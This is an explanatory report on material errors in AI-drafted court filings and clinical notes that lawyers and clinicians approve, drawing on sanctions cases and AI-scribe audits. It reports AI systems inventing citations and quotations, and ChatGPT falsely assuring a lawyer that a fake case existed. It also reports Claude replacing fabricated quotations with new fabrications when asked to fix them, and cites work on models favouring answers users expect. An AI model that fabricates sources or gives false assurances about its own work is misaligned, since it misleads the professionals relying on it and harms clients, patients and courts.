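# Material errors in AI-generated work approved by clinicians and lawyers

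## What does a professional's approval of AI-drafted work certify?

Lawyers and clinicians now use AI systems to draft texts that they then approve as their own. A lawyer may ask a chatbot for cases that support an argument. A clinician may use an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, or may send a patient an answer that an AI system wrote. Professionals approve, or sign off on, a text when they adopt it by signing the filing or note, or by sending the message. Some drafts contain a material error, meaning one that could change a decision such as a patient's treatment or a court's ruling. A material error that remains when the professional approves the text is an approved error, and other people may then act on it.

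### From draft to approval: a brief and a letter

In 2023 Jae S. Lee, a New York attorney, was writing a reply brief for a client whose lawsuit a federal court had dismissed. She wanted legal authority for a point she considered uncontroversial, that the minimum wage can be the basis for compensating an injured worker who has no income records for the previous year. By her own account, she searched for a long time, found nothing, and then asked ChatGPT. It gave her *Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Services*, with a volume, page, court and year. Lee did not read the case or confirm that it was valid. On September 9 she filed the brief, which cited *Bourguignon* and only one other court decision.

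The judges could not find the case. In November they ordered Lee to produce a copy, and she answered that she could not, because no such case exists. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the matter, upheld the dismissal because the client had persistently disobeyed orders to hand over evidence. The invented case did not affect the outcome, but it was still material, because a court that trusted it would have relied on a New York precedent that does not exist.

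The clinical document is a urologist's letter to a general practitioner. *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (Cockburn, 2026) reports that Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to AI transcription at her first appointment. After kidney stone surgery in March, she read the post-operative letter, which said that she micro-dosed psychedelic mushrooms and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys. Green says she has never taken them. She was receiving workers' compensation at the time and feared for her claim. When she complained, the urologist apologised and corrected the letter.

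The sentence's origin is less certain than the headline suggests. The urologist could not determine how it got there and attributed it to an error in the "dictation or transcription process". Green concluded that her doctor had not checked the letter. That is plausible, but the doctor may have read the letter and overlooked the sentence. Lee, by contrast, admitted that she had not read what she cited.

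In *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, Unutzer describes how an AI scribe's text normally reaches the patient's record. A microphone captures the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript. A model then picks out what seems clinically relevant and arranges it under the usual headings of a note. This draft enters the record only after the physician reviews it and signs it electronically.

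### What the signature certifies

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 requires an attorney of record to sign every pleading, motion or other paper. By presenting it, the attorney certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law, to the best of his or her knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The certification covers the inquiry and the resulting belief but does not guarantee the truth, so a lawyer who checked properly and was still wrong has complied with the rule.

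What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, but the Second Circuit set a minimum in Lee's case: lawyers must read the authorities they rely on to confirm that they exist and are valid. The judges could think of no other way to ensure that existing law supports an argument. Lee had pointed out that ChatGPT had given her reliable information before, when it helped her find a key for antique furniture, and that she had not cited any specific reasoning from the case. She also suggested that the court advise lawyers to be careful with AI. The judges replied that a licensed attorney needs no special rule on AI to know that her submissions must be accurate. They referred her to the court's Grievance Panel and ordered her to give her client a copy of the ruling, in Korean if necessary.

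Later decisions treat the failure to read as a breach in itself. In a trademark case in February 2026, Judge Failla held that a lawyer would have violated Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read, even if she believed his entire explanation (National Law Review, 2026). She also held that a judge must find bad faith before imposing sanctions on her own initiative, so a lawyer can violate the rule without being sanctioned in this way. Practice rules in the Southern District of New York, the trial court where she sits, make explicit that lawyers who use AI certify, by signing, that they have verified every cited source for accuracy. In *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, Richmond (2025) writes that lawyers often sign without considering what signing means, though this is a commentator's judgement and not a count.

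For clinicians, the hospital standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires every entry in a patient's record to be complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. The clause identifies who is responsible for the entry but, unlike Rule 11, does not require a reasonable inquiry. Unutzer interprets the federal requirement as having the responsible person review and sign the entry, and concludes that using AI does not shift responsibility.

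Malpractice law and professional regulators provide a firmer basis for the duty to check. According to Unutzer, US courts have held that physicians owe patients competent records and may be liable when a bad record leads to harm, although appellate courts have dealt little with scribes so far. Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health practitioners, expects clinicians to check all scribe output for accuracy, and its *Case studies* extends this to the transcript used to produce the note.

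A professional's duty to review a draft does not prove that they reviewed it. At an event held by the medical insurer Avant, one doctor described a letter that was missing the word "not", so a patient without epilepsy appeared to have it. Avant's *AI scribes in practice* reports that the letter had "dictated not sighted" at the bottom. The sender had approved the letter while telling the recipient that nobody had read it through.

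The two professions also differ in who else can check the work. A legal citation refers to a public document, so anyone with a legal database can try to find it, as the judges did with *Bourguignon*. Unless someone keeps the recording of a medical conversation, only the people who were in the room can say whether the clinical note is right, and the patient may never see it. Green discovered the error because she happened to read her own letter.

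Health services nonetheless rely heavily on the signature. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that none of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a medical device. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes the clinician's signature on every note as the reassurance on offer. But signing also releases the text for further use. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that others may copy a signed note, summarise it, assign billing codes from it or feed it into another AI tool, and that a small error can grow as this happens.

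### Why a language model invents

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. The software selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on very large collections of writing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) describes what the model learns from this training as conditional distributions and linguistic patterns. This procedure does not include looking statements up. The model produces true statements because they are common in the training text, and for a famous case the most likely continuation is usually correct.

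On an obscure point of compensation law, a model may have no real case to reproduce, but citations still follow a highly regular format. *Bourguignon* was cited as "114 A.D.3d 947 (3d Dep't 2014)", which means volume 114, page 947 of a series of New York appellate reports, from the Third Department in 2014. Even the court is plausible, because the Third Department hears appeals from New York's Workers' Compensation Board. A model trained on thousands of citations can produce one in the right format even when no such case exists. This is a hallucination, content that an AI system presents as fact but that has no basis in its source or in the world.

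Lee's request may have made this more likely, since she was looking for a case that supported her side. Developers commonly refine models with human ratings, and Okumura cites work by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which users tended to prefer answers that matched their expectations over accurate ones. The judges did not examine how ChatGPT produced this particular string, so this explanation accounts only for the type of error.

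An AI scribe works from a recording, which makes invention less likely but still possible. Speech recognition can mistake one drug name for a similar one. The model that writes the note can turn ordinary talk into a finding, because clinical notes contain many findings. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a page for users of such software, gives an example in which a parent remarks, "We've been exhausted with the kids lately," and the draft records that the patient reports fatigue.

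Retrieval is the standard remedy for invented citations. Before the model writes, a search program looks through a collection of real documents, such as court decisions, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model is then less likely to make up a citation because it can copy the correct one. But the search may return the wrong passage or none at all, and the model still writes by prediction. It can cite a real case for a point the case does not support, or fill a gap in the passages with plausible text. AI scribes, for example, always have their source document, the transcript, in their input, and they still make errors. Retrieval also means that finding a case in a database is a weaker check on a citation than it used to be, so someone still has to read the case.

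### Four types of material error

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians sorted errors into accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. To judge what approval certifies, it is more useful to sort errors by what a reviewer would have to do to notice them.

An invented statement has no source. Medical Economics (2026) reports that one draft from the Davis pilot told a patient to start taking aspirin that nobody had prescribed. A reviewer catches this kind of error by asking where the statement came from. Misstatements of a real source are harder to catch because the reviewer has to open the source. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* relays a case from the patient body Healthwatch England in which an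 AI tool recorded demyelination, a kind of nerve damage, when the MRI summary read "null demyelination", meaning there was no sign of it. Lawyers face the same problem when a genuine case does not support the point it is cited for. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that this happened inside one of the fake opinions in *Mata v. Avianca*.

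An omission leaves out a material fact that the source contains. Healthwatch England's examples include missing instructions for repeat prescriptions. The review *For the record* explains that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify because the reader has to notice what is absent, and no sentence on the page looks wrong. Finally, a wrong detail appears in a statement that is otherwise correct. One doctor at the Avant event found olmesartan where the note should have had irbesartan, a different blood pressure drug. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* reports that clinicians frequently revised such details, including names, doses and attributes of tests. Not all of these revisions necessarily corrected errors.

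The borders between these categories are not sharp. The epilepsy letter only dropped the word "not", but that misstated what the doctor dictated. *One note in three* describes a failure that published classifications did not cover. A clinician explicitly took back a treatment, and the note recorded it as given. This report counts that as a misstatement because the words were spoken and the draft got their status wrong. The finding comes from a single consultation, though the error appeared in the output of two products.

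Deciding whether an error is material also takes judgement, because materiality depends on what someone might do with the text, not on how much of it is wrong. The Davis physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if it stayed in the note. Another team could set a different threshold for materiality and report a different error rate from the same drafts.

### Three conditions for an approved error

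For a material error to be approved, the draft must contain it, the reviewer must miss it, and the professional must approve the text. Unutzer describes nearly the same chain for malpractice, which also requires that the documentation fall below the standard of care and that the patient suffer harm. He considers this sequence unlikely in any one case but warns that a high volume of consultations compounds the risk.

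Simple arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. Let N be the number of drafts that professionals approve, e the average number of material errors per draft, and c the catch rate, the share of those errors that reviewers correct before approval. The expected number of approved errors is then

N × e × (1 − c).

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 AI-drafted notes, one in twenty contains a material error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They therefore miss ten of the 50. If a better model halves the errors in the drafts, reviewers miss only five, provided they stay as careful as before. If they become less careful and catch only 60%, they miss ten again. Better drafts are therefore not enough to show that fewer errors get approved, and the reviewers' catch rate has to be measured too.

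Different evidence bears on each part. Audits of unreviewed drafts show how often drafts contain errors, but not what a reviewer would have done about them. Experiments with planted errors can measure the catch rate because the researchers know what there was to find, though people may read more closely in a study than at the end of a clinic. Errors found in approved work, as in *Bourguignon*, show that all the conditions have occurred together in real practice. They do not yield a rate, because they come to light only when someone goes looking or a patient happens to read a letter.

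Vainder (2026), a paediatrician who uses an AI scribe herself, writes in *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* that small invented details are easy to miss when the clinic is moving quickly. Her opinion is informed and can suggest where to look for errors, but it isn't based on measurement.

Approved work contains little evidence of how it was reviewed. Medical Economics reports that physicians in the Davis pilot signed nearly 15% of notes without editing them. Some may have read an accurate note carefully and found nothing to change, while others may not have read the note at all. The signature is the same in both cases, but reviewers who miss an error because they didn't read the draft need a different remedy from those who read it and didn't notice the error.

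Psychologists explain missed errors mainly by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently as one otherwise would. According to Okumura's summary, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and distinguished complacency (relying on automated advice) from bias (adopting that advice without verifying it). They attributed both to how people allocate attention, which is why people skip checks especially often under heavy mental load. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed research centred on clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on matters such as diagnosis and treatment, and documented how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what mitigates it. Both reviews predate today's language models, so newer experiments would have to show whether their findings apply to a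 full page of drafted prose.

Lee's explanation is consistent with automation bias, since she said she trusted ChatGPT partly because it had been reliable before. But she had also missed several deadlines and had already failed to find a real case, and a lawyer in that position has other reasons not to check carefully. Because the definition depends on the check a person would otherwise have made, showing automation bias requires researchers to compare how the same kind of reviewer treats work that did not come from a machine.

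## How did false citations get past the lawyers who signed?

Court orders on sanctions are the most detailed record of how lawyers check AI-drafted work. A judge who suspects invented citations can order the lawyers to explain in writing how they prepared a filing, and can then question them under oath. The lawyers are trying to limit a penalty, and judges disbelieve some of what they say, but the orders usually establish who wrote the text, who read it and which checks nobody did.

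### *Mata v. Avianca*: a review for style

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022 because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca moved the case from state court to a federal court where his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise. Peter LoDuca, from the same firm, became the attorney of record, but Schwartz kept doing the work. In January 2023 Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on claims arising from international flights. Schwartz wanted legal authority to support the reply that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit.

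In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge Castel (2023), who sanctioned both men, traced the research through Schwartz's chat history. The firm's database gave only limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz, who had never used ChatGPT before, thought it was a kind of super search engine. He first asked it to argue his point, and it produced general statements with no case law. He then asked for supporting cases, specific holdings and more cases, and it supplied them every time. He never had the full text of any of these decisions. He looked for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, could not find it, and relied on it anyway. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one.

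LoDuca, a second lawyer, read the filing before signing it under penalty of perjury on March 1, 2023. He checked for poor flow and large grammatical errors, which ChatGPT rarely produces. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, so he did not look at any of the cited decisions or ask about the research.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel searched for the cases himself, could not find several, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The two lawyers responded on April 25 with more text from ChatGPT, which they presented as excerpts from the decisions. Anyone who read the excerpts would have had doubts, because *Varghese* starts as a claim over one man's death and becomes a different man's complaint about missing a flight because of overbooking, and another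 decision cites itself as precedent. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and the reply was that the case existed and could be found in the main legal databases.

Castel imposed a single penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The penalty was for more than the March filing. He wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done when Avianca first questioned the cases. The lawyers' own counsel accidentally cited three of the invented cases as authorities in a brief for the sanctions hearing, and had to correct it.

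### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*: three rounds of AI review

Schwartz could plead that ChatGPT was new. By June 2025, when Steven Feldman filed a brief for Affable Avenue in a trademark suit, *Mata* was two years old and Feldman knew of it. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant in the suit, found that at least 13 of the cited cases did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. MacMull first wrote to Feldman privately and asked him to withdraw the brief by the next day. Feldman replied by asking MacMull to check his new draft. At the later hearing, Feldman said that 14 of the 60 cases were invented.

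In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Failla reconstructed Feldman's method from testimony she found evasive and often incoherent. He had given up a fuller legal database because of its price and searched with Google and vLex, a cheaper service with some AI functions. For larger cases he would go to a bar association library that gives the public access to Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, but he said he didn't have time to do so for this one. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, used Paxton AI to check the brief's citations, and then ran the brief through AI again. When Failla asked, he conceded that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

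Feldman suggested that the automated checks had put the false citations into the brief and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe this and accepted only that AI had made up the cases and that he had never verified them. If his account was true, three rounds of review added errors to a brief that had started with real cases. Either way, the software missed false citations that a person could have caught by looking them up in a database.

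Feldman continued to submit false citations after the first warning. When Failla ordered him to explain, his answer included a long passage on the scribes of ancient Assyria and a quotation from *Mata* that is not in *Mata*. Failla traced the quotation to a 2023 article about the risks of ChatGPT on the website of the law firm Goldberg Segalla. In August, while awaiting his hearing, Feldman submitted another brief with another non-existent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had correctly cited the real *Himmelstein* decision he needed in his own earlier papers. He said that he had listed his cases in a spreadsheet and gone through the citations one by one, without reviewing the substance.

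Failla entered default judgment against Affable in February 2026, so the company lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. Before taking such a harsh step, federal judges in New York consider whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, whom he harmed, whether he repeated the misconduct, whether he corrected it and whether he is likely to do it again. Failla found against Feldman on every point and gave particular weight to the repetition. Nobody accused Affable itself of anything, but parties are bound by what their lawyers do.

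On October 9 Failla also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work in exposing him. According to National Law Review, Feldman argued that this work had been unnecessary. Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report other lawyers' faulty citations, and that MacMull had saved her considerable time. She reduced the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman works alone and has limited means. However, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that he had given MacMull's side "the runaround" when they tried to collect directly. MacMull's client was a fellow defendant and also wanted the suit dismissed, so MacMull had less reason than an ordinary opponent to look for faults in Feldman's brief.

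### The Chicago Housing Authority: other partners read the motion

Goldberg Segalla, the firm whose article on ChatGPT had appeared in Feldman's letter, submitted a false citation in 2025. The firm was defending the Chicago Housing Authority against two families who said lead paint in public housing had made their children ill. The families had won judgments of more than $32 million, and the firm's motion asking the judge to reconsider relied on *Mack v. Anderson*, supposedly an Illinois Supreme Court decision.

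Danielle Malaty, a partner, had obtained the false case from ChatGPT. HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble* reports that she told Judge Thomas Cushing she had not checked it because she did not think ChatGPT could invent precedent. Her text then got past other partners. Lead counsel did not treat reading the cited cases as part of the final review. Several experienced lawyers had handled the motion by the time it went to court, but none had looked up the case.

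The firm dismissed Malaty in June and apologised for what it called one attorney's unintended error. The families' lawyers checked the firm's other filings and submitted a new motion for sanctions, alleging several false citations across multiple filings (Above the Law, 2025). If they were right, one lawyer's misunderstanding of ChatGPT is a poor explanation for the whole episode, because the firm's reviewers had more than one chance to notice false citations.

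Judge Cushing imposed financial penalties on those who had approved the text. Beecher Local's *Judge* (2025) reports that the order of December 5, 2025, required $49,500 from the firm and $10,000 from Larry Mason personally. The total is $59,500, which some reports round to $60,000. Cities 92.9 adds that the money goes to the families' law firm. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* explains that Mason had signed off on the motion, while Malaty, who had used ChatGPT, received no sanction but had already lost her job.

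### *Brooks v. Lowe's*: the reviewer caught the errors

In a Louisiana case, Paul Wilkins represented a man who said he had tripped over a security cable in a Lowe's store. Wilkins had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, draft a brief about what evidence the jury should hear, then gave the draft to a law clerk, who found that it contained invented quotations. Wilkins asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without further review. That version contained new fabrications, according to the sanctions order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reprints in part.

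In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, Edwards (2026) describes finding the false citations himself while deciding the motion, without the other side pointing them out. The brief cited *Tompkins v. Cyr* for a rule about earlier settlements, but he found nothing about settlements in the decision, and the cited page was about sanctions. He then checked the other citations and listed six quotations that do not appear in the five real decisions they were attributed to.

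Not all six errors were material. In one, the brief had "policy" where the court had written "purpose", which would hardly change a ruling. Another was an invented sentence in which a New York court affirmed that injured plaintiffs may decide for themselves when to have treatment. Wilkins's client was accused of destroying evidence by having surgery before the defence could examine him, so a judge who trusted that sentence could have ruled differently. All five decisions exist, so a reviewer who only looked up the case names would have found nothing wrong.

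On May 18, 2026, Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000. He commended the lawyer's candour but found it hard to understand how someone who had just seen Claude invent quotations could trust it to fix them. Wilkins has promised that a person with a law degree will check every citation and quotation before filing. Lowe's, the opposing party, had wanted the sanction order to cover the entire firm. *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company accused the firm of habitually misquoting the law, but Edwards did not make that finding.

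The case also shows why a catch rate has to count errors corrected rather than errors noticed. The clerk noticed the false quotations, but the court still received a brief with false quotations in it. Claude had rewritten the passages, and the clerk's check covered only the draft from before the rewrite.

### *Ayinde v Haringey*: the English High Court

In England, Haringey Law Centre instructed a junior barrister, Sarah Forey, to act for a homeless man seeking accommodation from the London borough of Haringey. She drafted and signed grounds of claim that cited five non-existent cases. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the law centre dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. A High Court judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. Two senior judges in the Divisional Court then considered, in June 2025, whether to begin proceedings for contempt of court, an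 offence that can lead to prison.

Forey denied using AI to find the cases, but the judges did not accept her account. In their view, she had either deliberately put in fake citations or used AI tools and denied it, and either would meet the threshold for contempt proceedings. They chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and they had questions about her supervision, but referred her to the barristers' regulator. They also referred the law centre's solicitor, who had relied on her as counsel, to the solicitors' regulator.

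The judges heard a second case alongside hers, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research himself, using AI tools, and his solicitor had used it without checking it. The judges called it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on his client for legal research.

### Two judges who withdrew their own orders

Judges have also signed rulings with errors of this kind. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misstated outcomes. In the same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The original order named parties who were not in the case.

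Senator Charles Grassley published letters from both judges in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help prepare a draft. According to the letters, both judges' drafts reached the public docket before the usual review.

These accounts are short and nobody tested them under oath. If they are right, the judges had a checking procedure, but the document went out before it was checked. LoDuca's failure was different, because he did read the filing, but for grammar. Lawyers could also withdraw a paper as quickly as Neals did, but an order binds people as soon as a court issues it.

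### What the lawyers offered as reasons

Lawyers in the early cases usually said they had not known that AI could invent citations. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", and Malaty said much the same two years later. Castel accepted that Schwartz had misunderstood ChatGPT at first, but not that he still did in May 2023, after reading Avianca's brief and failing to find *Varghese*. By 2026 the excuse was much less effective. Edwards wrote in Wilkins's case that ignorance of AI's risks no longer excuses anyone.

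Lack of time is a recurring explanation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) reprints a Pennsylvania decision on a lawyer named Rajan, who believed his deadline was about to expire. Judge Kai Scott replied that she would readily have granted an extension if he had asked. Rajan also argued that he mostly handled business matters and left court filings to local counsel, that his opponent had refused to discuss the dispute, and that Scott's standing order on AI did not clearly require verification by a human. These arguments did not persuade Scott, who thought a first-semester law student would know to check that an authority supports the point. Rajan had been a lawyer for nearly 40 years. He had also already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions, partly for made-up cases, so this filing is hard to attribute to inexperience with AI.

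Feldman's complaint about the cost of databases deserves more sympathy. Westlaw and Lexis are expensive, and Failla conceded that unreported decisions can be hard to reach without them. But *Himmelstein* was a published decision, the library was free, and a lawyer who cannot verify a citation can leave it out. Failla's answer sensibly makes lawyers responsible for citing only what they can verify, although clients whose lawyers cannot afford the databases may get briefs with fewer supporting cases.

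A few lawyers maintain that they did check. In New York, Tricia Lindsay told Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein that she manually compares case names and citations with legal databases. He called her statement "obviously false" because, if she had done so in this case, she would have seen at once that the citations were fake (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, 2026). His count of fabricated citations left out wrong page numbers, wrong case names, and real cases that Lindsay cited for the opposite of what they held, though he thought the last practice might deserve a sanction too. He fined her $2,500. His inference would be weaker for a misread holding, which a lawyer can miss after honest work, than for an invented case, which a search exposes immediately.

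Pellegrin, a Louisiana lawyer whose arguments appear in a 2025 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, said his brief contained an inaccurate citation and quotation but did little harm because its legal points were correct under existing law. The wording of Rule 11 gives this defence some support, since it concerns legal contentions and not individual citations. The defence fits less well with the Second Circuit's requirement that lawyers read what they cite. A judge who is given a correct rule with a false authority still has to find the real authority before she has any reason to believe the rule.

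### Where carelessness ends and bad faith begins

The distinction mattered to Failla and Castel because both were acting on their own initiative and so had to find bad faith. Castel explained that the standard is lower when an opponent asks for sanctions. The lawyer then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and one who doesn't can be sanctioned for an objectively unreasonable statement. A lawyer gets no such period when the judge initiates sanctions, so the judge has to consider the lawyer's state of mind.

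A lawyer acts in bad faith if he knows that a case is fake, or if he is aware of a high probability that it is fake and deliberately avoids finding out, which lawyers call conscious avoidance. Being negligent, foolish or mistaken is not enough. Castel applied this test to Schwartz, reasoning that poor research alone would have been merely unreasonable, but that Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without success and concealed this from the court. The case against Feldman was stronger, because MacMull had shown him the false citations and Failla had warned him in writing before he filed the later ones.

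LoDuca is the harder case because he testified that it never crossed his mind that the cases were bogus, and someone who suspects nothing can't be avoiding the truth on purpose. Castel answered that an inadequate inquiry may be only unreasonable, but signing after no inquiry at all is bad faith. That comes close to treating a failure to check as a state of mind. Castel did not need to go so far, because he had other evidence. LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and that the firm's research tools were limited. He had forwarded Avianca's brief without reading it, and he had obtained extra time by telling the court that he was on holiday when in fact Schwartz was. Castel contrasted him with a young lawyer in an earlier case who had signed a false complaint after relying on his client's sworn statement and the firm's files. That lawyer had no reason to suspect anything,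 and the court did not sanction him.

Judges elsewhere ask whether the lawyer *should* have known that his citations were wrong, a simpler test because nobody has to prove what he suspected. Scott decided that Rajan should have known. Wilkins's case shows how much the choice of test can matter. He had just learned that Claude had invented quotations in the brief, and he filed the corrected version without confirming anything, which looks very much like conscious avoidance as Castel defined it. Edwards stressed that Wilkins knew the risks, but he also praised his honesty, and the fine was $1,000.

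What lawyers do after discovery seems to affect the outcome at least as much as the errors themselves. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, described a brief whose quotations, citations and assertions lacked support in the case law. *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports 21 errors and a finding that the lawyer's answers were themselves "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable". Wilkins admitted everything and paid $1,000, while Feldman kept filing and explaining until his client lost the case. The amounts in these cases can't be compared directly, because the judges used different powers and the lawyers had very different means.

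### Four ways the check failed

Some lawyers did not check at all. Rajan submitted what an AI system had produced, and Malaty did not look up *Mack v. Anderson*. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports an extreme example from New York litigation involving a company called LiveVideo. The company's lawyer had let other people use his login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One of them still contained a line from the AI tool introducing a revised and more coherent version of the text, which anyone skimming the paper would have noticed. He later admitted that he had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of the motions that followed.

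Signing filings without reading them is also a known risk for local counsel, lawyers whom an out-of-town colleague brings in because they are admitted to the court concerned. In a fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides filed briefs with invented cases. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports that one lawyer on each side had used AI without verifying the results, and that a local lawyer on each side, whose signature the court required, had signed electronically without reviewing the filing. Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned the local lawyers too and described the case as an example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp". The sanctions included fines of $1,000 to $3,500 and a two-year ban from practising in the district.

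Where lawyers delegated the check to a colleague, each person could believe that someone else had read the cases. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, and the law centre in *Ayinde* relied on its barrister. Ropes & Gray report another Louisiana case from 2025, in which a lawyer left the drafting and review to a law clerk and a second lawyer and did not know that the brief had gone through ChatGPT or a similar program. Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* describes two firms that signed a brief in a planning dispute. One lawyer had written it with Westlaw's AI tool and ChatGPT and shared the draft with his co-counsel, but a trip without phone service left no time for the second review. The judge disregarded several of the brief's arguments because of the invented cases, which also harmed the client.

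Delegation is normal in law firms, as Castel acknowledged in the first lines of his order. A partner who gives research to an associate is entitled to assume that the associate found the cases somewhere. That assumption is no longer safe when the associate uses AI, but the finished brief looks the same, so a supervisor who does not know about the AI use cannot tell that the draft needs a different kind of review.

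Feldman delegated the check to AI most thoroughly, but Schwartz also asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citation, and Wilkins asked Claude to correct its own quotations. Software can help with this work if it compares each citation with a database of real decisions and a person reviews the result. ChatGPT answered Schwartz by generating a likely reply, as it had when it produced *Varghese*, without making that comparison, so its assurance added no evidence that the case was real.

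Finally, some lawyers checked only the form. LoDuca read for grammar, and Feldman went through a spreadsheet of citations without reading the decisions. This takes time and leaves lawyers feeling that they have reviewed the brief. It would also have caught many problems in older briefs, where a wrong page number or a clumsy paragraph was often a sign of hurried research. In *Brooks*, the case names were real and the quotations read like law, and Edwards found the first error only because he opened *Tompkins* and looked for the rule.

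## How many signed court filings contained AI errors?

People outside the case know about the false quotations in *Brooks* because Edwards noticed them and wrote an order. Every count of AI errors in court filings includes only errors that somebody noticed and that a court wrote about in a decision researchers can find.

The best-known count is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions from around the world. Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, started it in April 2025. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

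That total includes both lawyers and people who represent themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, published the latest breakdown after downloading the database on 12 October, when it held 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 US entries, 587 involved a lawyer and 885 a self-represented litigant. In about 20, the AI user was someone else, such as a judge or an expert witness.

### What an entry stands for

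Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on content an AI system had made up. An opponent's accusation is not usually enough, but he makes exceptions at his discretion for some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. In one Kansas case from January 2026, the court did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin listed the case and noted that his own citation checker, PelAIkan, had found at least two.

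Each entry in the database is a court decision, which may concern one false quotation or several briefs with many invented cases. The same dispute can appear more than once. A copy of the database from late January 2026 lists a Maryland case twice under the same date, with the defendant's name spelled differently. These could be two separate orders or a duplicate entry.

Charlotin's database includes warnings and orders to explain, so an entry doesn't necessarily mean that the court punished anyone. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers were flagged for a professional sanction, such as a suspension. It also found 158 entries, including some of those 116, that recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000.

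Most of the errors Charlotin records are serious, though he does not test whether they are material. LawDistrict, a legal documents website, analyzed 3,609 errors from cases like these, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Of those errors, 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresented cases and 20% were false quotations.

### The trend among US lawyers

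Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. One more entry has no date. Courts issued an average of about 17 such decisions a month in 2025 and about 39 a month in 2026.

More recently, though, the number of logged cases has fallen. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These figures seem to cover all parties worldwide, because the first two quarters total 897, far more than the 574 US cases that Legal Reader gives for the same half-year. They do not show whether lawyers in particular are making fewer errors.

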